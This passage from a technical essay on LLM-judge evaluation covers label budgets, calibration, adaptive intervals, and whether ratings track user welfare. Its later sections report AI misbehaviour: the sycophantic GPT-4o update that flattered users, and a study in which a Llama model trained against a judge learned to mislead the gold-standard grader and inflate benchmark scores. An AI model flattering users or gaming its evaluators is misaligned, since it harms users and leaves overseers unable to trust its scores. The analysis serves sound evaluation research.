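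m/n = √[((1 − R²)/R²) × (c_S/c_Y)].

On the Arena benchmark, a label from GPT-5 cost about 16 times as much as a score from the judge. With that cost ratio and an R² of 0.4, the best label share is √(1.5/16), or about 31 per cent, compared with the team's 5 per cent. The team's 5,000 scores cost as much as about 312 labels, and it also bought 250 labels, so its total spending would buy about 562 labels.

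| Plan at equal cost | Labels | Scores | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current mix | 250 | 5,000 | 0.0125 |
| Labels alone | 562 | 0 | 0.0105 |
| Best mix | 467 | 1,526 | 0.0098 |

At these prices, the team would have done better to ignore the judge than to use it as it did. More than half of its money went on scores, although nearly all of the remaining error came from having few labels. (If the scores already exist, their cost is sunk and the team should use them all.)

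Even the best mix is only slightly better than labels alone. For the same precision, its cost as a fraction of the cost of labels alone is

[√(R² × c_S/c_Y) + √(1 − R²)]².

This fraction is 0.87 for the team, a saving of 13 per cent. As labels become more expensive relative to scores, the first term approaches zero and the fraction approaches 1 − R². The saving therefore cannot exceed R².

| Cost of a label ÷ cost of a score | Saving, R² = 0.15 | Saving, R² = 0.4 | Saving, R² = 0.7 |
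|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | None | 13% | 43% |
| 100 | 8% | 30% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 37% | 67% |
| No limit | 15% | 40% | 70% |

A rating from a human expert can easily cost 1,000 times as much as a score. The best label share is then about 4 per cent, so the team's 250 labels and 5,000 scores are close to ideal. Their standard error is 0.0125, while spending the same money on labels alone would give 0.0157.

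Using a judge saves money only if labels are much more expensive than scores. With an R² of 0.4, a label has to cost at least 8 times as much as a score, and with an R² of 0.15, about 25 times as much. In the benchmark, GPT-5's labels cost 16 times as much as GPT-4.1-nano's scores. If the R² of 0.15 from Sood's Arena sample is typical of the benchmark, spending the whole budget on labels would have estimated a single policy's mean slightly better than buying scores too. A better calibration function could reverse this.

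### The square-root law in Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan derive the same rule in an appendix and call it the "square root law". They write it in terms of the evaluation and calibration variances from section 4. For the augmented estimator, these variances are σ²R²/n and σ²(1 − R²)/m, which gives the rule above.

They apply it by estimating ω, the share of the total variance that comes from calibration, from a pilot study rather than by using R². At the best mix, ω equals the share of the budget spent on labels. For the invented team at a cost ratio of 16, calibration accounts for 97 per cent of the variance but labels account for only 44 per cent of the spending, which is a sign that the team should buy more labels. At the best mix, both shares are 83 per cent.

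Landesberg and Narayan also give a cruder check, which is to collect more labels when ω is above 50 per cent and more prompts when it is below 20 per cent. These thresholds don't depend on prices. When a label costs 1,000 times as much as a score, ω is 97 per cent at the best mix of the two, so a team that followed the 50 per cent threshold would keep buying labels long after scores had become the better purchase.

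In their example, 1,000 prompts and 50 labels gave an ω of about 90 per cent, from which they calculate a best label share of 17 per cent. These figures imply an R² of 0.69. With the R² of 0.15 from Sood's sample, ω would be 99 per cent and the formula would give a label share of about 60 per cent. Adjusting for response length may explain some of the gap. But the 17 per cent is likely to be too low, because the jackknife they use to estimate calibration variance probably understates it. Its intervals were much too narrow in their coverage tests.

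### The smallest difference a study can detect

A team comparing two policies needs to know how small a difference its study could reveal. The usual measure is the smallest true difference that would be statistically significant 80 per cent of the time. For two independent estimates with the same standard error, this is

(1.96 + 0.84) × √2 × standard error,

or about four standard errors. With a standard error of 0.0125 for each policy, the team could detect a difference of 0.049. The best mix at a cost ratio of 16 would lower this to 0.039. To detect a difference of 0.02, the team would need about 1,770 labels and 5,800 scores for each policy, because halving the detectable difference takes four times the budget.

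The formula is too pessimistic if both policies answer the same prompts, because part of the error then cancels. Landesberg and Narayan suggest starting in a new field with about 2,000 prompts, a quarter of them labelled, and using the results to plan later studies. They also recommend spreading a fixed number of labels over more prompts. This always helps if scores are free, but they don't account for the cost of the extra scores.

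### Ninety-nine per cent accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost

The abstract of *Causal Judge Evaluation* reports 99 per cent pairwise ranking accuracy at one fourteenth of the cost. By the formula above, even a fairly good judge can save only 13 per cent at the same cost ratio. Both figures can be right because they are based on different comparisons.

In that comparison, the expensive alternative was to have GPT-5 label all 5,000 responses from each of five policies, which cost $55 at November 2025 prices. The cheaper method cost $4.05, with $0.55 for 250 labels and $3.50 for 25,000 judge scores. But labelling everything gives far more precision than most teams need. With the invented team's figures, each policy's mean would have a standard error of 0.0035. A team satisfied with 0.0125 could label about 403 responses per policy, without the judge, for $4.43 in total. Most of the fourteenfold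 saving therefore comes from using fewer labels. None of the 13 methods on the benchmark uses $4.05 worth of labels and no judge scores, so the results don't show how much the judge contributed.

The 250 labels also serve all five policies. For a single policy, Landesberg and Narayan put the saving at 8.8 times. Sharing the labels is reasonable if the calibration holds across policies. To extend the square-root law to shared labels, they multiply the best label share by the square root of the number of policies.

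Ranking the policies also takes less precision than estimating their means. If the shared calibration function is 0.01 too high at most scores, it raises all five means by about 0.01 and leaves their order unchanged. The remaining error in the difference between two policies comes mostly from sampling prompts, and for the invented team it would be about 0.003 when the policies have similar scores. Errors that affect only one policy don't cancel, so this advantage also depends on transport.

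The 99 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it appears. It comes from runs on the full set of prompts, which all use the same responses and judge scores and differ only in which responses have labels, so fifty such runs are not independent tests of the ranking. Four of the ten policy pairs also include the deliberately unhelpful policy, which is easy to rank last. Averaged over all sample sizes and label fractions, accuracy was 94 per cent, which the paper calls more representative, and the raw judge scores reached 91 per cent without any labels.

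The $4.05 leaves out the audits that the paper recommends. Auditing the other four policies with 50 to 200 labels each would add $0.44 to $1.76. Labelling everything would cost 9 to 12 times the new total. Landesberg and Narayan estimate that audits add 10 to 20 per cent to the cost, but with 200 labels per policy they would add 43 per cent.

### What the labels did in the coding experiment

In the programming experiment from the previous section, accuracy improved as labels were added. For the two policies that passed their audits, raw scores had a typical error of 0.048. The last column of the table below gives the standard error of a plain average of the same number of independent labels, for a pass rate of 87.4 per cent.

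| Labels | Error with calibrated scores | Plain average of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0.039 | 0.047 |
| 97 | 0.033 | 0.034 |
| 244 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| 487 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 974 | 0.008 | 0.011 |

Landesberg and Narayan describe the falling error as a benefit of calibration that grows from 18 to 84 per cent, but the plain average improves almost as much. The pass rate of the policy used for calibration was within 0.2 percentage points of the other two, so a team could have reported that pass rate for all three policies and been nearly as accurate. This judge's scores barely distinguished correct code from incorrect code, and the labels probably account for most of the improvement.

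### Why a judge rarely doubles the value of a label

With unlimited judge scores, the variance of the estimate falls to σ²(1 − R²)/m, so m labels give the same precision as m/(1 − R²) labels without a judge. The factor 1/(1 − R²) is 1.67 for the invented team. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this factor can't exceed 2 when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

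The proof assumes that each response is either right or wrong, that the judge also gives a right-or-wrong verdict, and that the labelled responses are a random sample. Its first part uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimators, to show that no unbiased estimator can have lower variance on such data than PPI++ with the best weight. The remaining question is how large R² can be.

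Let b be the share of responses that are good and a the share of verdicts that are correct. The proof considers every way of dividing the judge's mistakes between good and bad responses, and finds that R² is highest when the judge catches every bad response and all its mistakes are false alarms. In that case

R² = sensitivity × (1 − b)/[(1 − b) + (1 − a)].

Suppose 90 of 100 responses are good and the judge makes ten mistakes. At best, it fails all ten bad responses and ten good ones, so half of the responses it fails are bad. Its sensitivity is 80/90, R² is 0.44, and each label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge's scores. If the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, good responses make up at least half of those it fails, so neither the fraction in the formula nor R² can exceed one half.

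The result is an upper limit, and real judges often fall well short of it. Models tend to make the same mistakes, which makes a weaker model a poor judge of a stronger one. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A answers those 80 and 5 others correctly, and model B answers the same 80 and 15 others correctly. When the judge marks them against its own answers, A agrees with it on 95 questions, including 15 that both get wrong, while B agrees on only 85. The judge therefore ranks the better model second. Dorner and colleagues show that in cases like this, even the best correction makes each label worth at most 1.125 labels used without the judge.

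A judge that often agrees with experts may not save any labels either. If 90 per cent of responses are good and a judge passes 90 per cent of all responses at random, it agrees with the experts 82 per cent of the time and gets the mean exactly right, but it saves no labels because its R² is zero.

They tested the limit by having language models judge one another on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and by comparing GPT-4's preferences with those of experts on MT-Bench. The judge's scores could multiply the effective number of labels by at most a factor below 2 in every case except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Using the judge's probabilities for each answer instead of its single answer raised this maximum factor, but it stayed below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. It slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was 5 per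 cent less accurate than the judge.

### When the limit doesn't apply

The limit applies when judging is about as hard as answering. A judge that has a reference answer only needs to compare two texts, so it may make far fewer mistakes than the model it evaluates. Dorner and colleagues show that if it makes half as many, the limit rises from 2 to 4. A developer with plenty of training data could also build a specialised judge, and many companies use cheap models that a stronger model can judge well.

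As the policy improves, however, the judge's scores can save fewer labels. If a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 and half the responses are good, its R² is 0.64, and each label used with its scores gives as much precision as 2.8 labels alone. When 90 per cent of responses are good, the same judge's R² is 0.39 and each label is equivalent to only 1.6. Lee and colleagues also find that their corrected judge has its largest advantage over human labels when about half the responses are good.

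The theorem also doesn't cover sampling some responses more often than others, though the gains from doing so may be modest. Dorner and colleagues calculated the factor for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The factor stayed below 2 in every subject when GPT-4 judged two stronger models, and exceeded 2 in only six subjects when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4.

The invented team's experts give graded ratings, so there is no share of correct answers to compare with the judge's, and the theorem doesn't directly apply. But the factor is still 1/(1 − R²) for graded ratings, so the judge would need an R² above 0.5, or a correlation above 0.71, for each label to be worth more than two labels used without the judge.

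### Choosing which responses to label

Labels improve the estimate more where the predictions are less reliable. Suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.10 for half of the team's responses and 0.25 for the other half. The most efficient plan divides the 250 labels in proportion to these standard deviations, so 71 go to the first half and 179 to the second. Random sampling would need about 18 per cent more labels to reach the same precision.

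Careful selection helps little if the analysis doesn't correct the judge's bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tests this by using a judge's comparisons to find the best few items. Choosing the most informative comparisons without correcting the bias raised the share of top items found from 0.50 to only 0.51. Correcting the bias alone raised it to 0.61, and doing both raised it to 0.82.

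A team usually learns where the predictions are unreliable only as labels come in, so it would like to use earlier labels to choose which response to label next, and to stop when its interval is narrow enough. Ordinary intervals aren't valid when used this way. If a team checks a 95 per cent interval at ten evenly spaced points, there is about a 19 per cent chance that at least one of the ten intervals misses the true value, and the team may stop at that point.

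### Intervals that allow continuous monitoring

*CELEUS* (2026) combines adaptive labelling with intervals that remain valid however often the team checks them. It starts with a fixed pool of responses, each with a predicted outcome, and repeats four steps:

1. Give every unlabelled response a chance of selection, with higher chances where the prediction seems likely to be wrong. No chance may fall below a set minimum.
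2. Draw one response and label it.
3. Estimate the pool's mean from the earlier labels, the predictions for everything else, and a correction for the new residual.
4. Update the interval, and stop if it is narrow enough.

The correction divides the residual by the response's chance of selection and by the size of the pool. Suppose a pool of ten responses has four labels that add up to 2.8 and six predictions that add up to 4.5, which together give a mean of 0.73. The next response has a 25 per cent chance of selection, a predicted label of 0.8 and an actual label of 0.5. Its residual of −0.3 changes the estimate by −0.3/(10 × 0.25), or −0.12, to 0.61. A single estimate is noisy, but the average over the responses that might have been drawn equals the pool's true mean, even if the chances of selection depend on all the earlier labels.

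The interval comes from an *e-process*, which works like a series of bets. For each possible value of the mean, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the next estimates will differ from that value. If the value is correct, the bets are at best fair, and the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The interval excludes every value whose gambler has reached 20 dollars. Because the 1 in 20 bound covers the whole series of bets, the team can check the interval after each label and stop whenever it likes.

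The method then widens the interval to allow for the difference between the pool and the wider population. The guarantee requires outcomes to lie within known limits and predictions to stay fixed during labelling. The predictions don't have to be accurate, and poor ones only make the interval shrink more slowly.

The researchers tested the method on three classification tasks with known answers: SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews), MMLU and AG News (the topic of news articles). The target models had 67 to 72 billion parameters, except for one that combined eight 7-billion-parameter networks. The researchers used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to help choose which items to label. The table gives the median number of labels needed for a 95 per cent interval with a total width of 0.05.

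| Method | SST-2 | MMLU | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard e-process, random labelling | 6,889 | 8,144 | 15,336 |
| *CELEUS* without predictions or adaptive choice | 3,844 | 5,110 | 8,298 |
| Full *CELEUS* | 3,156 | 3,242 | 5,840 |

The full method needed 54 to 62 per cent fewer labels than the standard e-process. The version without predictions or adaptive choice needed 37 to 46 per cent fewer, so much of the saving came from a better way of building the interval. Adding predictions and adaptive choice to that version reduced the number of labels by a further 18 to 37 per cent. The introduction to *CELEUS* puts this last gain at 10 to 23 per cent, apparently because it subtracts one percentage saving from the other.

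In a separate simulation, the method's final intervals missed the true value 2.1 per cent of the time, within the permitted 5 per cent. The intervals from Cer-Eval, an earlier method that regroups the test items as labels arrive, missed it 16.1 per cent of the time.

Being able to stop at any time takes more labels. A team that fixed its sample size in advance and labelled at random, without a judge, would need at most 1,537 labels for an ordinary 95 per cent interval of the same width. *CELEUS* needed two to four times as many. It also needs a large pool. The three tasks had between 68,000 and 128,000 items, so the allowance for the wider population was only about 0.005 on each side. With the invented team's 5,000 responses, the allowance would be 0.021 on each side before the team had labelled anything, almost as wide as the ordinary margin of 0.024 that the team already gets from 250 labels.

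## Does the oracle label measure welfare?

Every interval so far has been for the mean oracle label. The invented team has good evidence that its experts would rate the assistant's responses between 0.68 and 0.73 on average, but it cares about the ratings only because they are supposed to reflect how much the responses help people. For any response, the difference between the welfare outcome and the predicted label has two parts:

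Y\* − f(S) = (Y\* − Y) + (Y − f(S)).

The second part is the residual, which the labelled sample measures. The first is the error in the expert's rating as a measure of benefit, and none of the team's data bear on it because nobody observed Y\* for any response. Averaged over everything the policy writes, this becomes

E[Y\*] = E[f(S)] + E[Y − f(S)] + E[Y\* − Y].

The augmented estimator accounts for the first two terms but not the third. Random noise in the ratings averages out, but a bias the experts share does not. Suppose they like thorough answers that many users find too long to follow, and so overrate the assistant by 0.05 on average. That is four times the team's standard error, so the team's interval would contain the mean welfare outcome only about 2 per cent of the time, even if it covered the mean rating at its nominal rate. More data would lower that figure, as with the naive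 interval.

### The bridge assumption

Landesberg and Narayan state a condition that makes the missing term zero and call it the *bridge assumption*:

E[Y\* | X, A] = E[Y | X, A],

where X is the prompt and A is the response. They define Y\* as the label that an idealised deliberation would give, which is roughly what people would conclude with enough information and enough time to think. Under the assumption, the average oracle label matches that conclusion for every prompt and every response.

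This is more than the team needs. As with transport, estimating a single mean requires only that the errors average zero, and ranking two policies requires only that the average error be the same for both. The stronger version has the advantage of applying to any policy, including those not yet built.

The bridge assumption is much harder to test than transport because the team needs some observation of Y\*, and more oracle labels don't help. Landesberg and Narayan call the choice of oracle a governance question outside their statistical framework, and say that it requires domain expertise and checks that the label measures the intended concept. Separating the two questions seems reasonable, since the same scores and labels are compatible with very different values of Y\*.

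Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-5 as the oracle in their benchmark, so the results are about predicting GPT-5's scores and contain no evidence about human benefit. They expect real users of the method to use human raters or business metrics as the oracle instead.

### What different labels miss

| Label | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | A thumbs-up after the answer | Mistakes the user hasn't discovered yet |
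| Expert review | A doctor's rating of medical advice | The user's circumstances, and whether the user followed the advice |
| Later behaviour | Returning next month, or renewing | Why the user returned, which may be habit or dependence |
| Considered judgment | The user's opinion a month later | People who don't reply, and what would have happened without the advice |

A user who gives a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation can't yet know most of the consequences of the advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, describes earlier experiments in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. In other experiments, flattering advice changed how people felt about their relationships.

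*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. The researchers used Claude models to flag conversations in which the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a delusion. Users gave flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. To validate the flags, the researchers compared the models' ratings with human ratings on a four-level scale, and over 95 per cent were within one level. This is a weak check, because a classifier that always output "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The result is therefore better evidence that users favour conversations Claude flags than that they favour harmful ones.

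The researchers also looked for signs that users had acted on a distortion, such as regret over taking the assistant's advice. They found such signs in 0.018 per cent of conversations and consider this a lower bound, because users who regret following advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) measures immediate mood and later wellbeing. It compares models steered to seek a relationship with the user against models steered to avoid one. The relationship-seeking models improved people's mood during conversations by 2.5 percentage points more, but this benefit faded over repeated sessions and psychosocial health did not improve. A judge calibrated to immediate mood would have scored the relationship-seeking models higher, although the initial difference in mood was small.

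Later behaviour can also be a misleading measure of welfare. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to artificial characters, twice about a year apart. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing through less interaction with other people, yet a company that measured success by retention would count those users as satisfied. The study is observational, and people may turn to chatbots because their social lives are getting worse. Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants completed the second survey. The researchers statistically corrected for dropout, but the accuracy of the correction depends on assumptions about why people left.

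Netflix has come closest to directly testing judge scores against later outcomes. *From Benchmarks to Real-World Impact* (Guo, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) summarises a talk by Bahareh Azarnoush on evaluating promotional material such as artwork and trailers. Netflix uses LLM judges to score qualities such as tone and clarity, then estimates the causal effect of those qualities on short-term engagement and long-term retention. This is the right kind of study, but the summary contains no figures, and retention is not the same as benefit to viewers.

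At the same conference, Zachary Lipton discussed software that turns recordings of medical visits into clinical notes. His team has no reference notes to compare the outputs with, and its scoring rubrics keep growing as customers complain. Labels from before and after a rubric change measure slightly different things, so a team that pools them may not know which outcome its interval describes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

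On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the release. Offline evaluations, which OpenAI treats as a proxy for usefulness, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.

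Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, and it launched the model because of the positive signals from users.

Users' ratings had also influenced the training, because the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

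If users' immediate approval is the oracle label, much of the failure was in the gap Y\* − Y. A judge calibrated to that approval would have predicted it more accurately and made the case for release look stronger. The judge would probably also have passed a transport audit, because the labels themselves favoured the flattering responses.

However, the case doesn't test calibration, because OpenAI published no scores and outsiders can't calculate how far approval differed from benefit. The offline evaluations may also have simply mispredicted what a careful rater would have said, and better calibration could have helped with that. The testers' unease looks important in hindsight, but OpenAI doesn't report how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless. User feedback also helped expose the problem within two days of the full release, so it can be informative even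 when approval rates from a small test are misleading.

### A third tier of labels

The team can treat its expert ratings the way it treated the judge's scores, as cheap predictions of something better. It chooses k of its 250 labelled responses at random and obtains a more careful label for each. For example, it could ask the users a month later how much the answer helped, on the same scale from 0 to 1. The augmented estimator then gains one more correction:

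(1/n) Σ f(Sᵢ) + (1/m) Σ [Yᵢ − f⁽⁻ⁱ⁾(Sᵢ)] + (1/k) Σ [Yᵢ\* − Yᵢ],

where the last sum runs over the k responses with the third label, which stands in for Y\*.

Suppose 50 follow-ups average 0.05 below the experts' ratings of the same responses, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2. The estimate falls from 0.703 to 0.653. The new term has a variance of 0.2²/50, or 0.0008. If the differences are unrelated to the ratings and scores, this adds to the earlier variance of 0.000155. The standard error is then 0.031, and the interval runs from 0.59 to 0.71. Averaging the 50 follow-ups alone would give a standard error of 0.045, so including the ratings and scores still makes the estimate more precise.

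More than four fifths of the variance now comes from having only 50 follow-ups, so more judge scores or expert ratings would hardly narrow the interval. Fifty follow-ups are also too few to establish that the experts overrate the assistant. According to the power calculation in section 6, they would detect a gap of 0.05 only 42 per cent of the time, and detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take almost 130 follow-ups.

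If expert ratings predict the follow-ups poorly, the team can give the ratings less weight, as PPI++ does with raw scores, or fit a second calibration function that predicts the follow-up from the rating.

Follow-ups can easily go unanswered, which undermines the lottery. Suppose only 37 per cent of users reply, the same share as in the Character.AI study, and their answers average 0.65. If nothing is known about the others, the average for all users could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.87. The team would do better to pursue 50 users persistently than to email 500 and analyse whoever answers.

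The third label also needs its own bridge assumption, because users may not know a month later whether the advice was good. A follow-up is most useful when its likely errors differ from the experts'. A second panel of similar experts would probably share the first panel's preference for long answers, so the correction would be close to zero whether or not those answers helped anyone.

### Widening the interval by a stated bound

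A team that can't obtain better labels can state the largest average gap it thinks could exist between rating and benefit. If that bound is 0.05 in either direction, the team extends its interval by 0.05 at each end, so an interval from 0.68 to 0.73 becomes 0.63 to 0.78. Intervals widened this way contain the mean welfare outcome at least 95 per cent of the time if the bound is right.

Most of this width doesn't depend on the sample size. Having experts rate all 5,000 responses would reduce the margin only from 0.074 to 0.057.

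Comparing two policies is harder because the experts might underrate one by 0.05 and overrate the other by 0.05, so the margin of error for the difference grows by 0.10. If a new system prompt raised the mean rating by 0.08, the team couldn't conclude that the prompt had raised welfare, however many ratings they collected. If the experts overrate both policies equally, the errors cancel and the margin doesn't need to grow. Equal overrating is a reasonable assumption for two similar policies, but not if the new policy flatters its users more.

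The bound of 0.05 is an assumption that ratings alone can't check, though follow-ups from an earlier policy could provide a rough basis for it. The team can also work backwards from its decision. If it would keep the assistant as long as mean welfare exceeds 0.60, the experts could overrate the assistant by almost 0.08 before the lower end of the original interval, once corrected, fell to that threshold. Readers can then decide whether a gap that large is plausible.

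### Training against the judge

A high R² means that the judge predicts outcomes well for the responses a policy usually writes. Training a model to raise its judge score changes the policy and favours any high-scoring response, including kinds the original policy almost never wrote.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the assistant's responses contains a phrase that earns the judge's top score, and those responses are worthless to the user. A random sample of 250 has a 22 per cent chance of including one, and responses this rare would lower R² by less than 0.02. If the team uses the score as a reward, training reinforces the phrase whenever it appears, so it becomes more common. Once nearly every response contains it, the mean score is close to 1 and the mean label is close to 0, even though the original R² was correct for the old policy.

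In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a judge's accuracy on ordinary responses predicts what happens when models train against it. Their oracle was a "gold-standard judge", OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores, some giving only a score and others reasoning in writing first. They then trained three small chat models by reinforcement learning, using the small judges' scores as the reward, and had the gold-standard judge score the chat models' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

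The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge on 738 ordinary responses, where 100 is perfect agreement. It also gives the gold-standard scores of the chat models after training.

| Judge used for training | Agreement | Gold-standard scores after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, score only, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, not shown the gold standard's reasoning | 85.1 | Low |
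| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold standard's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, not shown the gold standard's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold standard's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

Agreement on ordinary responses was a poor guide to the outcome of training. The judge with the highest agreement produced models with low gold-standard scores. The two 4B judges differed in agreement by less than one point, which could easily be chance in a sample of 738, but their results were opposite. All the chat models came close to the highest possible reward from the judge used to train them.

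The high gold-standard scores were misleading too. The researchers inspected more than 100 responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained against the 4B reasoning judge. They found that it had learned to mislead the gold-standard judge instead of doing what users asked, and that it did so consistently. They rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times but could not prevent this. The method also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. The Llama model scored 89.6 per cent on creative writing, above the 85.2 per cent scored by Google's much more capable Gemini 2.5.

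The two kinds of failure correspond to the two parts of the error. In the failures with low gold-standard scores, the small judge's scores had stopped predicting the oracle label, which a transport audit with gold-standard labels would have revealed. In the failures with high gold-standard scores, the oracle labels were wrong, so the same audit could have passed. Only reading the responses exposed the problem. An audit halfway through training could also have missed later behaviour, because gold-standard scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly.

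The experiment used small chat models and no panel of human raters, and the other two chat models did not do as well on Arena-Hard. This particular method might not work on a stronger oracle, although longer training might then produce another that does. The experiment also shows why a team should keep some labels out of training. The gold-standard judge was used both to train the small judges and to grade the chat models trained with them. Similarly, OpenAI used thumbs-up data both to train the GPT-4o update and to help decide whether to approve it.

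### Whether improvements still match

*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a different test for scores used in training. Its abstract compares optimisation to the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine's supply of steam matched to demand by reducing the steam when the engine runs too fast and letting more in when it slows down. By analogy, training against a score is useful only while improvements in the score match improvements in the outcome. The talk argues that reward hacking depends on this match rather than on the correlation between score and outcome.

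The abstract contains an argument but no data, though the idea suggests a practical check. Suppose the team trains its assistant in rounds and labels a fresh random sample after each round.

| Training round | Change in mean predicted label | Change in mean expert rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| 2 | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| 3 | +0.05 | −0.02 |

The team should stop after the second round at the latest, even if scores and ratings remain just as strongly correlated within each round. As in the surrogate paradox, that correlation doesn't show what happens when the policy changes.

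The check needs many labels. If each round's mean rating has a standard error of 0.0125, the change between two rounds has a margin of error of about 0.035. The team could barely distinguish the first round's improvement from zero, and couldn't tell whether the second round had helped. Using the same prompts in every round would reduce the margin of error.

The check also depends on which label is used. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the small reasoning judges' scores and the gold-standard scores rose together while the responses became useless, so comparing the two would have given no reason to stop. To catch that failure, a team has to compare the change in score with the change in a third-tier label that was not used in training, such as the user follow-ups.
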